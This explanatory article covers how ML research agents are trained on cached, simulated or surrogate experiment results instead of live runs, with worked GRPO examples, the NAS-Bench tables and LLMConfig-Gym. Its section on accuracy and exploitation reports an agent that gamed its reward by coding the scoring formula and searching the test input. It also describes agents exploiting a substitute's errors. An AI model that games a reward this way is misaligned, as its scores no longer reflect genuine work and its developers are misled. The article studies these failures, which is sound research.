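# Cached and simulated experiment results in the training of machine-learning research agents

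## Why training an ML research agent is expensive, and what can stand in for a run

A machine-learning research agent is a language model that runs experiments. Given a problem and some data, it writes a program to train a model, runs the program, reads the score or error message, and revises the code. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) describes the usual build as a language model with tools for inspecting data, editing code, executing experiments and reading validation feedback. Developers can improve such an agent by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Every attempt requires experiments, which take GPU time. Instead of running the experiments an agent requests, some developers therefore return a stored result, replay a record of earlier work, or have a model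 predict the outcome.

A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task during training, including every experiment the agent asks for. A *live run* is an experiment that a machine actually executes. A *substitute* is anything that returns an experiment's result without a live run.

### Searching with a fixed model

Many of the tasks come from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 of these competitions into an offline test, in which an agent wins a medal if its score would have earned one on the human leaderboard. Each attempt gets up to 24 hours and one A10 GPU. The best agent in the paper, OpenAI's o1-preview model running inside a program called AIDE, won medals in 16.9% of competitions. AIDE (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) is a tree search over programs. Following a fixed rule, it drafts a few programs,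 repairs the broken ones, and otherwise makes one change at a time to the best program so far. It runs each new program and uses the score to decide which one to build on next. On the leaderboard of OpenAI's *mle bench* repository, the best entries from early 2026 reach 61.3%, or 77.8% counting an entry whose developers acknowledge using leaked test labels.

Reinforcement learning is appealing because it changes the language model inside an agent, which AIDE never does. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on each of 12 MLE-bench tasks. It beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger 2024 model running inside AIDE, by an average of 22%.

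### One update, step by step

For each update, the developers have the current agent attempt each task in a batch several times. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each attempt, or rollout, as a sequence of alternating actions and observations. At each step, the agent's context contains the task description and everything that has happened so far. The agent writes an action, usually code. The environment executes the code and returns an observation, such as printed output, an error or a metric. When the agent submits or runs out of steps, a grader scores the final output on hidden test data, and that score becomes the reward for the whole rollout.

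The training algorithm then has to turn rewards into changes to the model. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. GRPO compares each rollout only with the other rollouts of the same task. If a group has rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the *advantage* of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

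If four rollouts of one task earn rewards of 0.75, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.35, the mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the advantages are +1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1.00. The update makes the actions in the first rollout more probable and those in the other three less probable, in proportion to these numbers. To keep the model from moving too far at once, the formula also clips large changes in probability and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. The update adjusts the probabilities of only the agent's own actions. The agent conditions on the observations but is not trained to produce them.

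GRPO measures an attempt's advantage relative to other attempts at the same task, so it needs many attempts per task. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. This is practical in mathematics because a reward model can score a written answer without running an experiment.

### Where the GPU time goes

A hypothetical update has 64 tasks and 8 rollouts of each. Every rollout includes 10 experiments, and each experiment occupies one GPU for an hour, so the update uses 64 × 8 × 10 = 5,120 GPU-hours. Even with 512 GPUs, it takes ten hours because the agent has to see each result before it designs the next experiment. A hundred such updates would use 512,000 GPU-hours.

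Training agents to repair ordinary software involves the same multiplication, but the last factor, time per execution, is far smaller. Their rewards come from unit tests, short programs that check whether code behaves as it should, and Zhou and colleagues note that these finish in seconds. On standard machine-learning tasks, they measured an average of nearly 200 seconds per execution. At 200 seconds, the hypothetical update would take about 284 GPU-hours; at 5 seconds, a plausible figure for unit tests, it would take about 7 hours of machine time. Zhou and colleagues cut execution time more than 13-fold by giving the agent very small datasets, while still executing every run.

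Adding hardware helps less than one might expect, because generating text and executing programs scale differently. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a server can generate text for many rollouts in one batch, so an extra rollout adds little work, but each execution needs its own sandbox and its own GPU. In the paper's measurements, training a 4-billion-parameter agent took 883 GPU-hours with live runs and 269 when a language model predicted the results. A 9-billion-parameter agent took 1,174 and 330. Executing the agent's programs therefore used roughly 70% of the compute in training with live runs.

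Slow experiments also distort what the agent learns. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang trained for one to three days on eight A100 GPUs per task, with many workers sending in results as they finished. In a fixed period, a one-minute program returns ten times as many results as a ten-minute program, so it updates the model ten times as often, and the slowest programs may time out and receive no reward. On one text-classification task, the agent settled on a logistic regression that ran in under a second, although slower programs scored better. Yang and colleagues cancel the imbalance by multiplying each update by the program's running time. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, hold that time should count, and penalize each action for the time it uses. A substitute that returns every result in a few seconds removes the imbalance, but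 the agent then can't see how long its program would have taken unless the result includes a running time.

### Four substitutes for a live run

A *lookup table* stores results that developers computed in advance for every configuration the agent may choose. A *replayed log* is a record of past agents' actions and results, reused in training; it covers only what those agents tried. A *surrogate* is a model fitted to past results that predicts a score for a configuration or a program. A *simulator*, which many papers call a world model, is a language model that predicts the text an execution would return, including errors, logs and scores.

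An invented experiment shows the difference. The agent is training an image classifier and has to choose between learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the network's weights. In the third column, the agent has also written a bug into the code that loads the data.

| Source of the result | Rate 0.001 | Rate 0.003 | Rate 0.003, with a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
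| Live run | Training log, 90.8% accuracy | Training log, 91.6% | Error message |
| Lookup table holding 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 | 90.8% | Not on the menu | Cannot arise: the agent picks settings and writes no code |
| Replayed log of agents that tried 0.001 and 0.1 | Recorded log, 90.8% | Nothing to return | Nothing to return |
| Surrogate that takes only the settings as input | 90.6% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
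| Simulator | Predicted log, 90.1% | Predicted log, 92.3% | Predicted error, or a normal-looking log if it misses the bug |

The lookup table and the replayed log return real measurements, but only for experiments that someone has already run. The table therefore excludes most of what a researcher does. The surrogate and the simulator can return results for experiments that nobody has run, but those results may be wrong. Of the four, only the simulator can respond to arbitrary new code with the kind of text that the agent would see after deployment.

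### Three jobs that a result does

An experiment result can be used in three ways, and the same error does different harm in each. The agent uses the result as an observation when deciding what to try next, and the training algorithm uses it as a reward. A result, or a prediction of one, can also determine which of several candidate programs gets a live run.

When a predicted result is used as an observation, predicting 92.3% instead of 91.6% is harmless if the agent would have kept the learning rate anyway. Predicting a clean log for a program that would have crashed is much worse. Every later action depends on the history, so the agent spends the rest of the rollout building on broken code and gets no practice reading error messages. If the final program still gets a live run, the reward reflects the crash, and the main loss is a wasted rollout.

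Errors in the reward change the model itself, and GRPO's arithmetic shows which ones matter. If a substitute overrates all four rollouts in the earlier example by 0.10, the mean rises by 0.10 and the advantages stay as they were. Now suppose it overrates only the worst rollout and returns 0.95 for it where a live run would give 0.35. That rollout's advantage goes from −1.00 to +1.41, the largest in the group, and the update reinforces the worst behaviour most. Near-ties are a quieter problem. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, a smaller standard deviation gives larger advantages. Four equally good rollouts to which a noisy substitute gives 0.51, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.49 come out with advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1, as if the differences were real. (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation, which avoids this magnification.)

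Their paper also separates two parts of the error. The predicted reward is

$$\hat r(\tau) = r(\tau) + b(\tau) + \xi(\tau),$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the score that rollout $\tau$ would get from a live run, $b(\tau)$ is the bias that remains after averaging many predictions for the same rollout, and $\xi(\tau)$ is noise with mean zero. Noise makes each update less reliable, and smaller steps reduce its effect. Bias moves the average direction of the updates. Under their assumptions it adds a term to the final shortfall that grows with the square of the largest bias and that neither longer training nor smaller steps can remove.

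When a predictor is used only to choose which programs to run, its errors do limited damage, because each chosen program gets a live run whose result replaces the predicted score. Overrating a bad program wastes one experiment, but underrating a good one is worse because nobody runs it and discovers the error.

### Accuracy and exploitation

Two questions apply to every substitute: how far its answers depart from live runs, and what an agent learns from the departure.

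*Prediction accuracy* means how closely the answers agree with live runs. Two measures of it are common in the literature. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs of candidates in which the predictor picks the one that scores higher when run; guessing gives 50%. *Spearman correlation* measures agreement between two rankings, from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose that live runs give 90.8%, 91.6% and 91.2% for learning rates of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01, and that a simulator predicts 90.1%, 92.3% and 89.5%. The simulator orders two of the three pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 67%, and its Spearman correlation is 0.5. Both measures ignore the size of the errors, so they suit a predictor that picks candidates but are a poor guide to whether an agent can trust a predicted score.

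High accuracy on past experiments does not guarantee that a substitute will be reliable in training, because training changes which experiments the agent proposes. Suppose a surrogate fitted to learning rates up to 0.1 wrongly predicts excellent results at 0.5, where a live run would fail. Testing the surrogate on past agents' results would barely reveal the error, because those agents rarely tried 0.5. But if an agent in training tries 0.5, a few tries are enough for the updates to make it propose that rate regularly. This is *exploitation*, which means gaining reward from the substitute's errors or contents in ways that would not gain it from live runs.

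Agents can also exploit loopholes in live runs. One task asked for the phrase that carries a tweet's sentiment. The agent that Yang, He-Yueya and Liang trained stopped using machine learning on this task. It coded the scoring formula directly, searched the test input for the best phrase, and earned reward from live runs for doing so. A fair test of a substitute therefore compares an agent trained on the substitute with one trained on live runs, and grades both live on tasks that neither has seen.

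Yang, Sarwar and colleagues ran this comparison. Their simulator was the same language model as the untrained agent, prompted to predict outcomes, so it had no outside knowledge to pass on. On held-out Kaggle competitions, the 4-billion-parameter agent started at an average leaderboard percentile of 7.3. Training on predicted rewards alone raised this to 12.9, while training on live runs raised it to 15.2. They then also graded about 10% of the groups live, used those pairs of scores to correct the predictions, and gave the live groups more weight when the predictions were noisy. This version reached 16.4 and used 286 GPU-hours. They prove only that it converges to the same optimum as live training, so chance may explain part of its margin over 15.2.

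Some predictors only guide a search like AIDE's, choosing which programs to run while the language model stays fixed. Their accuracy is still relevant to training, because a substitute that supplies rewards under GRPO must also rank candidate programs without running them. But it is probably an optimistic estimate of accuracy in training, since a fixed model does not learn from one search to the next how to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

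## Tables of trained networks and the models fitted to them: the NAS-Bench series

Neural architecture search (NAS) is the automatic design of neural networks. NAS researchers were replacing training runs with stored results several years before anyone trained language models to do machine-learning research. They also measured how far those results could be trusted.

White, Safari and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search*, describe the task as finding the best architecture $a$ in a *search space* $\mathcal{A}$, the set of architectures that a method may choose from. With $w$ for a network's weights and $\mathcal{L}$ for its loss, or error, the problem is

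$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a).$$

The second expression makes the search compute-intensive, because finding $w^*(a)$ requires training each candidate network. Work on the problem goes back to the late 1980s, but the field grew quickly only after 2017, when Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used reinforcement learning to propose architectures.

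Some of the searches that followed took months of computing time, so few groups could repeat them. A single search is weak evidence about a method, because both the search and the training involve chance. Research groups also trained their networks in different ways, so a gain that a paper credited to its search method could easily have come from the training recipe. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) cites a comparison on one popular search space in which better training techniques added 3% to test accuracy, while choosing the best architecture added less than 1%.

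### Two tables

Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) trained every network in a search space with the same recipe and published the results as *NAS-Bench-101*. The networks share an outline and differ only in the *cell*, a small graph of operations that the outline repeats nine times. A cell has at most seven nodes, including its input and output, and at most nine connections. Each of the other nodes applies a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution or 3×3 max-pooling. Seven nodes allow 21 possible connections and five choices of operation, which gives $2^{21} \times 3^5$, or about 510 million, descriptions. Most of these are invalid or describe the same computation as another, which leaves about 423,000 distinct architectures.

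Ying and colleagues trained each architecture on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. They used separate runs of 4, 12, 36 and 108 epochs, or passes through the data, with three random seeds at each length. A seed sets the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. This produced about 5 million trained networks and took over 100 years of computing time on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips.

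A query specifies an architecture and a training length. It returns the training, validation and test accuracy of one of the three runs, picked at random, along with the number of parameters and the training time in seconds. A search can keep a simulated clock by adding up the training times of its experiments, and stop when its time budget runs out. A searcher can therefore learn that slow experiments use more of the budget, even though every answer arrives in milliseconds.

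*NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) is a smaller table with more detailed entries. Its cell has four nodes and six connections, and each connection carries one of five operations, including "none", which removes it. That gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells, of which only 6,466 are distinct. Dong and Yang trained every cell on three image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. A query returns the loss and accuracy after every epoch, so the searcher sees a learning curve as in a live run. The trained weights are also available. Both tables remain in use, and *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) tests a new optimisation method on them.

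### Running a search on a table

Reinforcement learning on such a table is simple. The version in NAS-Bench-101 keeps a set of probabilities for each choice in the description of a cell. It repeatedly samples a cell, looks up its validation accuracy, and uses the REINFORCE algorithm to make choices that led to high accuracy more probable. It uses no language model and doesn't read or write text.

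Ying and colleagues ran this method and six others 500 times each, for up to 10 million simulated seconds per run. Actually training the networks during these runs would have taken over 900 TPU-years. The best three methods were regularized evolution, which mutates good architectures and discards the oldest, and two model-based optimisers called SMAC and BOHB. They matched the final result of random search in about a fifth of the time. Reinforcement learning began to beat random search at about the same point as these three, but approached the best architecture much more slowly.

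On NAS-Bench-201, a whole REINFORCE search took 0.12 seconds. Over 500 searches, the cells it chose averaged 93.85% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 93.70% for random search and 94.37% for the best cell in the table. These differences are so small that measuring them takes hundreds of repetitions. The lookup doesn't help every method. DARTS, for example, trains one large network that contains all the candidate cells at once, so it has no individual runs to look up. Its slower version took almost ten hours and chose a cell that scored 54.30% and was made entirely of skip connections, which pass their input on unchanged.

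A REINFORCE searcher that does well on a table has learned which choices score well in that table. It receives no description of the problem, so it learns nothing it can apply to a different one. Human users can also cheat if they know the table's contents. Dong and Yang worried that someone who knew the best cell would design a search method that favoured it, for instance by restricting the number of residual connections. They asked users not to favour particular operations and to report several runs.

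### From a table to a surrogate

A table needs a training run for every entry, and the number of entries grows very fast as architectures gain nodes. An eighth node in NAS-Bench-101's notation would add seven possible connections and one choice among three operations, multiplying the 510 million descriptions by $2^7 \times 3 = 384$. DARTS introduced a search space that became a standard in the field and has more than $10^{18}$ architectures. If each architecture took as much TPU time as in NAS-Bench-101, a table of that space would take more than 200 trillion TPU-years.

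Zela, Siems and colleagues (2020), in *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks*, trained about 60,000 architectures from the DARTS space and fitted models to predict the accuracy of the rest. The benchmark is better known as NAS-Bench-301. Researchers had built surrogate benchmarks for tuning training settings in 2015, but nobody had tried one on a space of this size.

A surrogate's accuracy depends on how well its data cover the search space. Of the 60,000 architectures, random search supplied 23,746. Nine other search methods supplied some 26,000 more, mostly from the better regions, where later searches would concentrate. About 1,000 came from regions known to be poor, and the remaining 10,000 or so were used for analysis. LGBoost, XGBoost and GIN did best among the models that Zela and colleagues fitted. The first two combine many decision trees, and GIN is a graph neural network that takes the cell's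 graph as its input. A separate model predicts training time, so that the benchmark can still simulate elapsed time.

### Why a fitted model can beat a stored result

Zela and colleagues found that a surrogate can be more accurate than a table of real measurements, because a stored result is only an estimate. The accuracy changes when the same architecture is trained again with another seed. A searcher wants to know the average over many seeds, but a table entry holds the results of only one to three training runs.

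Here is an invented example with five similar cells. The "average" column gives the error from predicting 93.16%, the mean of the five stored runs, for every cell.

| Cell | True average accuracy | One stored run | Error of the stored run | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93.2% | 92.5% | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| B | 93.0% | 93.4% | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| C | 93.4% | 93.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| D | 93.1% | 92.8% | 0.30 | 0.06 |
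| E | 93.3% | 93.2% | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Mean | | | 0.40 | 0.13 |

The average is the better estimate because random variation in the five runs largely cancels out and the cells themselves hardly differ. It would be by far the worse one if a sixth, similar-looking cell had a true accuracy of 90%. The method therefore depends on similar architectures performing similarly, as they do in NAS-Bench-101. Ying and colleagues measured accuracy along a random walk through the space, changing one operation or connection at each step, and found that accuracies were correlated up to a distance of about six changes. A fitted model also improves on plain averaging by learning which changes matter.

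Zela and colleagues tested this on NAS-Bench-101 by training a GIN on the results of only one seed. They then compared how well the GIN's output and the first seed's stored result predicted the average of the other two seeds. They repeated the test on 500 architectures from the DARTS space with five seeds each, again using one seed to predict the average of the rest. The errors are in percentage points of accuracy.

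| Search space | Prediction | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101 | One stored run | 0.453 |
| NAS-Bench-101 | GIN | 0.345 |
| DARTS | One stored run | 0.138 |
| DARTS | GIN | 0.113 |
| DARTS | LGBoost | 0.133 |
| DARTS | XGBoost | 0.151 |

On NAS-Bench-101, the GIN's error is 24% lower than the stored run's, and its Kendall correlation is higher, at 0.87 against 0.83. Kendall correlation is the share of architecture pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, so the GIN ranks about 93.5% of pairs correctly and the stored run about 91.5%. But the advantage depends on the model, and XGBoost did worse than the stored run on the DARTS space.

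The GIN outperformed the stored runs once it was trained on about 21,500 architectures, roughly 5% of the space, in a test that covered the whole space.

This comparison uses a table of single runs, but NAS-Bench-101 stores three runs per architecture. We can estimate how the GIN would compare with the average of all three from the published squared errors. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single run around its architecture's true average. The average of two other runs has variance $\sigma^2/2$, so the expected squared difference between it and a stored run is $1.5\,\sigma^2$. The measured value is 0.544 (in squared percentage points), which makes $\sigma^2$ about 0.363. The GIN's measured squared difference from the same two-run average is 0.302. Subtracting the 0.181 that comes from noise in that average leaves 0.121 for the GIN's own squared error. An average of three runs would have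 a variance of $\sigma^2/3$, which is also 0.121. A GIN trained on one run per architecture is therefore about as accurate as the average of three runs, and has no clear advantage over the full table. A GIN trained on all three seeds might be more accurate. Zela and colleagues acknowledge that a table with enough runs per entry would match the GIN.

Seed noise also does more harm in a stored result than in a live one. An agent that repeats a live run gets a fresh draw of the noise, which averages out over many rollouts. A table with one run per entry returns the same result every time, so the noise becomes a bias in the previous section's reward equation, and more training can't average it away. NAS-Bench-101 chooses at random among three runs, which restores some of the variation, but the mean of the three stays fixed. This matters most near the top of the table, where the differences are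 smallest. Eleven other architectures lie within two standard errors of NAS-Bench-101's best, so it is unclear which of the twelve is really best.

### Does a search on the surrogate resemble a live search?

Zela and colleagues also ran several search methods on the surrogate and plotted the best accuracy found against simulated time. They compared these curves with those from the live searches that had supplied the surrogate's training data. In both, the same methods took the lead at about the same time, and the methods finished in nearly the same order. The live results are limited to one search per method, however, because each search took 115 GPU-days.

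Testing a method on a surrogate trained on that method's own data is also somewhat circular. To avoid this, Zela and colleagues refitted the surrogate without the data from one method at a time. The search curves still looked right, but some of the predictions were poor. Without the data from DARTS, LGBoost had an $R^2$ of −0.09 on the architectures DARTS found, where 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means predictions no better than the overall average, and negative values are worse than that. Many of these architectures were full of skip connections, and the surrogate, which had been trained on few like them, predicted accuracies that were far too high. It still ranked them fairly well, with a Kendall correlation of 0.78 after rounding away tiny differences. For BANANAS, a method that concentrates on very good architectures, $R^2$ was 0.91, but the correlation was only 0.59 because the architectures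 were so close in accuracy.

Both failures can recur in reinforcement learning, where training may also lead the agent to unfamiliar or nearly tied candidates. Zela and colleagues tested a second surrogate, for a space called FBNet with about $10^{21}$ architectures, by training live the successive best architectures from one evolutionary search. The predictions had a high Spearman correlation of 0.895 with the live results, but even in this ordinary search, the surrogate overrated some of the architectures at the end.

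The most useful demonstration combined experiments on the surrogate with live ones. It used *local search*, which repeatedly moves from an architecture to a better neighbour. White, Nolen and Savani (2020) had found that local search did well on the tables but poorly on the DARTS space, where they were limited to 11.8 GPU-days. Running it on the surrogate reproduced the poor result in seconds. When Zela and colleagues let the search run ten times longer on the surrogate, it went from worse than random search to one of the best methods. They then confirmed the improvement by running the longer search live.

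The guidelines that Zela and colleagues give for future surrogates recommend publishing the full training code, so that researchers can check findings from the surrogate by training the architectures themselves. Developers can also improve the surrogate by training the architectures with the least certain or the highest predictions and adding the results to its data. Training those with the highest predictions protects more directly against overestimates, because a search will act on those predictions. The guidelines also recommend deliberately including known bad regions in the data, such as cells full of skip connections. When Zela and colleagues trained a GIN only on architectures above 92% accuracy, it overestimated the worse ones and ranked them poorly, with a correlation of 0.29.

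### What a table leaves out

The most serious limit for a research agent is that whoever builds the table decides in advance which experiments are possible. In NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201, the agent can rearrange a cell, but it can't change the optimiser, clean the data, train for longer than the table allows or write a new loss function. Ying and colleagues say their best architecture, at 94.32% accuracy, fell short of the best results of the time because they left out several techniques, including stronger regularization and larger networks. A human researcher would probably have tried those first. The comparison that Lindauer and Hutter cite, in which the training recipe mattered more than the architecture, suggests that they would have been right to do so.

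Fixing the training recipe has less effect on the ranking of architectures. In a smaller table that varied both architecture and recipe, Ying and colleagues ranked architectures by their accuracy under one shared recipe and again by their accuracy under each one's best recipe. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.92. The fixed-recipe table is therefore a fair guide to which cell is better, but an agent trained on it gets no practice in deciding whether to change the cell or something else.

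A surrogate can score far more architectures than a table can hold, but only within a fixed search space. NAS-Bench-301 can score any of $10^{18}$ architectures, all of them cells in the DARTS format with the same operations, dataset and training procedure. White and colleagues note that a small space full of hand-picked decisions is easy to search, while a large one built from basic parts takes longer but might contain something truly new. Searching these spaces could not have produced the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, because none of them includes the attention operation it is built on.

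## Training a language-model agent on a lookup table: LLMConfig-Gym

The searchers that learned from the NAS-Bench tables could not carry anything over from one table to another because they read no text. A language model can read a description of the problem, so it might learn a rule from one table that also holds in the next. Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AutoLLMResearch* with the settings used to train language models. They compiled results from finished training runs into a set of lookup tables called LLMConfig-Gym, trained a small language model on the tables for low-compute experiments, and tested it on the tables for high-compute ones. Their work is the fullest example so far of training an agent entirely on precomputed results.

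The agent is meant for developers who can do only a few training runs. Someone about to train a model with 7 billion parameters can't try fifty learning rates. Human researchers run small experiments, look for a trend and extrapolate it to the large model. Guo and colleagues want the agent to do the same, and give it one to five trials per problem.

### The four tasks

In the *architecture* task, the agent designs a GPT-2-style transformer by choosing its width, its number of layers and what each layer contains. The score is the sum of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and the amount of computation the model needs, both rescaled, so lower is better. In the *pretraining* task, the agent sets the learning rate and batch size, and the score is the final training loss. In the *GRPO-tuning* task, the agent chooses settings for GRPO, the algorithm that also trains the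 agent. These are the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. In the *data-mixture* task, the agent decides how much of each of 19 datasets to use for fine-tuning, and the score is an average over 17 benchmarks.

| Task | Options in the printed prompts | Training experiments | Test experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 20 listed designs | Models up to 350M parameters | Models up to 774M parameters |
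| Pretraining | 12 learning rates × 10 batch sizes | 9 settings: 60M–537M parameters, 2–8 billion tokens | 5 settings: 215M–537M parameters, 20–100 billion tokens |
| GRPO tuning | 18 combinations | Four academic subjects, 3B model | Two mathematics datasets, 3B model |
| Data mixture | 16 listed mixtures | 3B model | 7B model |

The architecture and data-mixture tasks offer entirely different options in training and testing. The widths, for instance, are 256, 512 and 1,024 in training but 320, 640 and 1,280 in testing. In the other two tasks, the options are largely the same in training and testing, but the best one differs.

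Only two of the tasks test the agent on larger models than it trained on. The GRPO-tuning task keeps the same 3B model and changes the subject and the number of examples. In the pretraining task, the amount of data grows, but no test model is larger than the largest training model. Guo and colleagues describe their tests as reaching 7 billion parameters or 20 billion tokens. Only the data-mixture task uses 7B models, and the listed pretraining tests include two that exceed 20 billion tokens, at 80 and 100 billion.

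A user of LLMConfig-Gym selects a task and an environment, such as a dataset and a model size, and asks for the available options. A query function then takes one configuration and returns its score in under a second, along with details such as the scores recorded during training. The agent sends its queries through a tool call.

### Which entries are measurements?

Guo and colleagues estimate that the training runs behind their tables took over a million GPU-hours. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used almost all of that, nearly a million GPU-hours, to train 3,700 language models for *Predictable Scale*, a study of how the best learning rate and batch size change with scale. Guo and colleagues did the GRPO runs themselves, using about 4,000 GPU-hours, or 0.4% of the total. The data mixtures come from ADMIRE IFT Runs, a public collection of 460 fine-tuning runs. Every table entry in these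 three tasks records a real training run.

The architecture entries are less direct. In *HW-GPT-Bench*, Sukthanker, Zela and colleagues (2024) wanted to cover spaces of up to $10^{48}$ transformers, far too many to train, so for each space they trained one *supernet*, the largest network in the space, and let smaller networks reuse parts of its weights. Each training step updated the largest network, the smallest and two random ones. They then sampled 10,000 architectures per space and measured each one's perplexity with its inherited weights, without training it separately. Finally, they fitted a small neural network to 80% of the measurements to predict the perplexity of architectures they had not sampled.

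LLMConfig-Gym returns either a measurement with inherited weights or a prediction from this surrogate. The surrogate's ranking of 2,000 held-out architectures had a correlation above 0.90 with the supernet's ranking. An architecture that does badly with shared weights might do well when trained alone, and neither the measurement nor the prediction would reflect that. The training and test tables both come from supernets built in the same way, so an agent that learned a quirk of supernets in training would also benefit from it in the test. The other half of the architecture score, the computation a network needs, is more reliable because it follows directly from the network's design.

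### From sampled rollouts to GRPO

Guo and colleagues sort the experiments in each task into small, medium and large. During training, the agent works on a medium experiment, and its prompt lists the best configurations from small ones. During testing, it works on a large experiment, and its prompt lists the best configurations from medium ones. The prompts printed in the paper list the best three or five configurations per experiment and state each experiment's scale, so the agent can look for a trend.

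The prompt also describes the task and gives the number of trials left. It instructs the agent to think of five candidates, estimate how each would score, choose one and query it.

Training starts with imitation. The developers sample 20 rollouts of each training problem from the untrained model and keep those that reach the best configuration in the table. If all 20 fail, they repair the one that came closest by cutting it off at its last or second-to-last trial, showing the model the best configuration, and asking it to continue towards that answer. The combined rollout reads as if the model had found the answer unaided. The developers then fine-tune the model on the successful and repaired rollouts for eight passes, a stage they call policy distillation.

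GRPO comes next. Guo and colleagues had first tried it on the untrained model, but the rollouts settled on mediocre configurations and the model stopped following the required format in long responses.

During GRPO, about 32% of rollouts still received the worst possible reward because of format errors. For example, an agent might list five values for a network with four layers. Guo and colleagues therefore changed the gym so that it answers an invalid request by looking up the valid configuration that shares the longest run of characters with it. This keeps the reward informative, but the agent receives a score for a configuration it didn't request. Matching characters also ignores numerical distance. Judged on the number alone, a learning rate of 0.002 would match 0.002762, which starts with the same characters, although 0.001953 is much closer.

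Looking up results instead of running the experiments saves a large amount of GPU time. The agents, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, are small open models trained on one machine with four A100 GPUs. Each update used 64 problems, with five rollouts per problem and up to five trials per rollout, for as many as 1,600 queries. The runs by Li and colleagues averaged about 270 GPU-hours, so 1,600 live runs of that size would take about 430,000 GPU-hours. The training experiments are smaller than average, but even if each took a tenth of that time, a single update would use 43,000 GPU-hours.

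### The regret reward

*Regret* is the gap between the score an agent got and the best score it could have got. Guo and colleagues base the reward on the regret summed over all trials. For an agent with $T$ trials that score $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the reward is

$$R = -\frac{T\,y_{\text{best}} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t}{T\,y_{\text{best}} - T\,y_{\text{worst}}},$$

where $y_{\text{best}}$ and $y_{\text{worst}}$ are the best and worst scores for the problem. If the agent repeats a configuration or submits an invalid one, the reward is −1.

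Suppose the best configuration in a table reaches 80% accuracy and the worst 60%, and an agent's three trials score 70%, 78% and 80%. Three perfect trials would add up to 240 and the agent's add up to 228, a shortfall of 12. The largest possible shortfall is 3 × (80 − 60) = 60, so the reward is −12/60 = −0.20. For evaluation, Guo and colleagues count only the best trial, which here has a regret of zero. (Their printed formula takes the maximum regret over the trials, which would pick out the worst one, but they describe it as a measure of the best configuration found.)

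The reward and the evaluation can disagree, as these invented episodes show.

| Scores of the three trials | Reward | Regret of the best trial |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 78%, 80% | −0.20 | 0 |
| 77%, 78%, 78% | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| 60%, 80%, 79% | −0.35 | 0 |
| 80%, the same configuration again, 79% | −1 | 0 |

The agent never finds the best configuration in the second episode, yet that episode earns the highest reward. Guo and colleagues chose the sum because rewarding only the best trial would also reward a lucky guess. But in the third episode, the first trial may have been useful for showing the agent which direction to avoid, and it still counts only as a loss. An agent trained this way has a reason to avoid informative experiments that will probably score badly.

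This reward also depends on the table, because it uses the best and worst scores for the problem, which developers know only if they have already run every option. Repairing failed rollouts depends on the table too, because it uses the best configuration. Using this training method with live runs would therefore mean changing the reward and the repair step as well as replacing the lookup.

### Results on the larger experiments

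The trained 4B agent had an average regret of 0.035 on the test experiments, compared with 0.247 for the same model before training. Guo and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt and the training.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Untrained, no results from smaller experiments | 0.302 |
| Untrained, reduced description of the task | 0.281 |
| Untrained, full prompt | 0.247 |
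| GRPO only | 0.190 |
| Distillation only | 0.144 |
| Distillation, then GRPO | 0.035 |

GRPO lowers regret by 0.109 when it follows distillation but by only 0.057 on its own. Part of the gain over the untrained model comes from better formatting, since the share of allotted trials that ended in a successful query rose from 82.3% to 98.6%. But GRPO alone raised that share to 97.9% and still left a regret of 0.190, so formatting can't explain most of the improvement.

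Guo and colleagues compared the agent with random search, with reusing the best training configurations unchanged, and with three 2025 models (GPT-5, o4-mini and Gemini) prompted to choose configurations. They also tested three meta-learning methods, which learn from past experiments how to search but assume that the options stay the same. On the architecture task, the 4B agent's regret was about 0.01 from the second trial on, and every other method stayed above 0.2. The results on the data-mixture task were similar. On the pretraining and GRPO-tuning tasks, the agent again had the lowest regret, with the meta-learning methods above 0.3 and the prompted models above 0.25.

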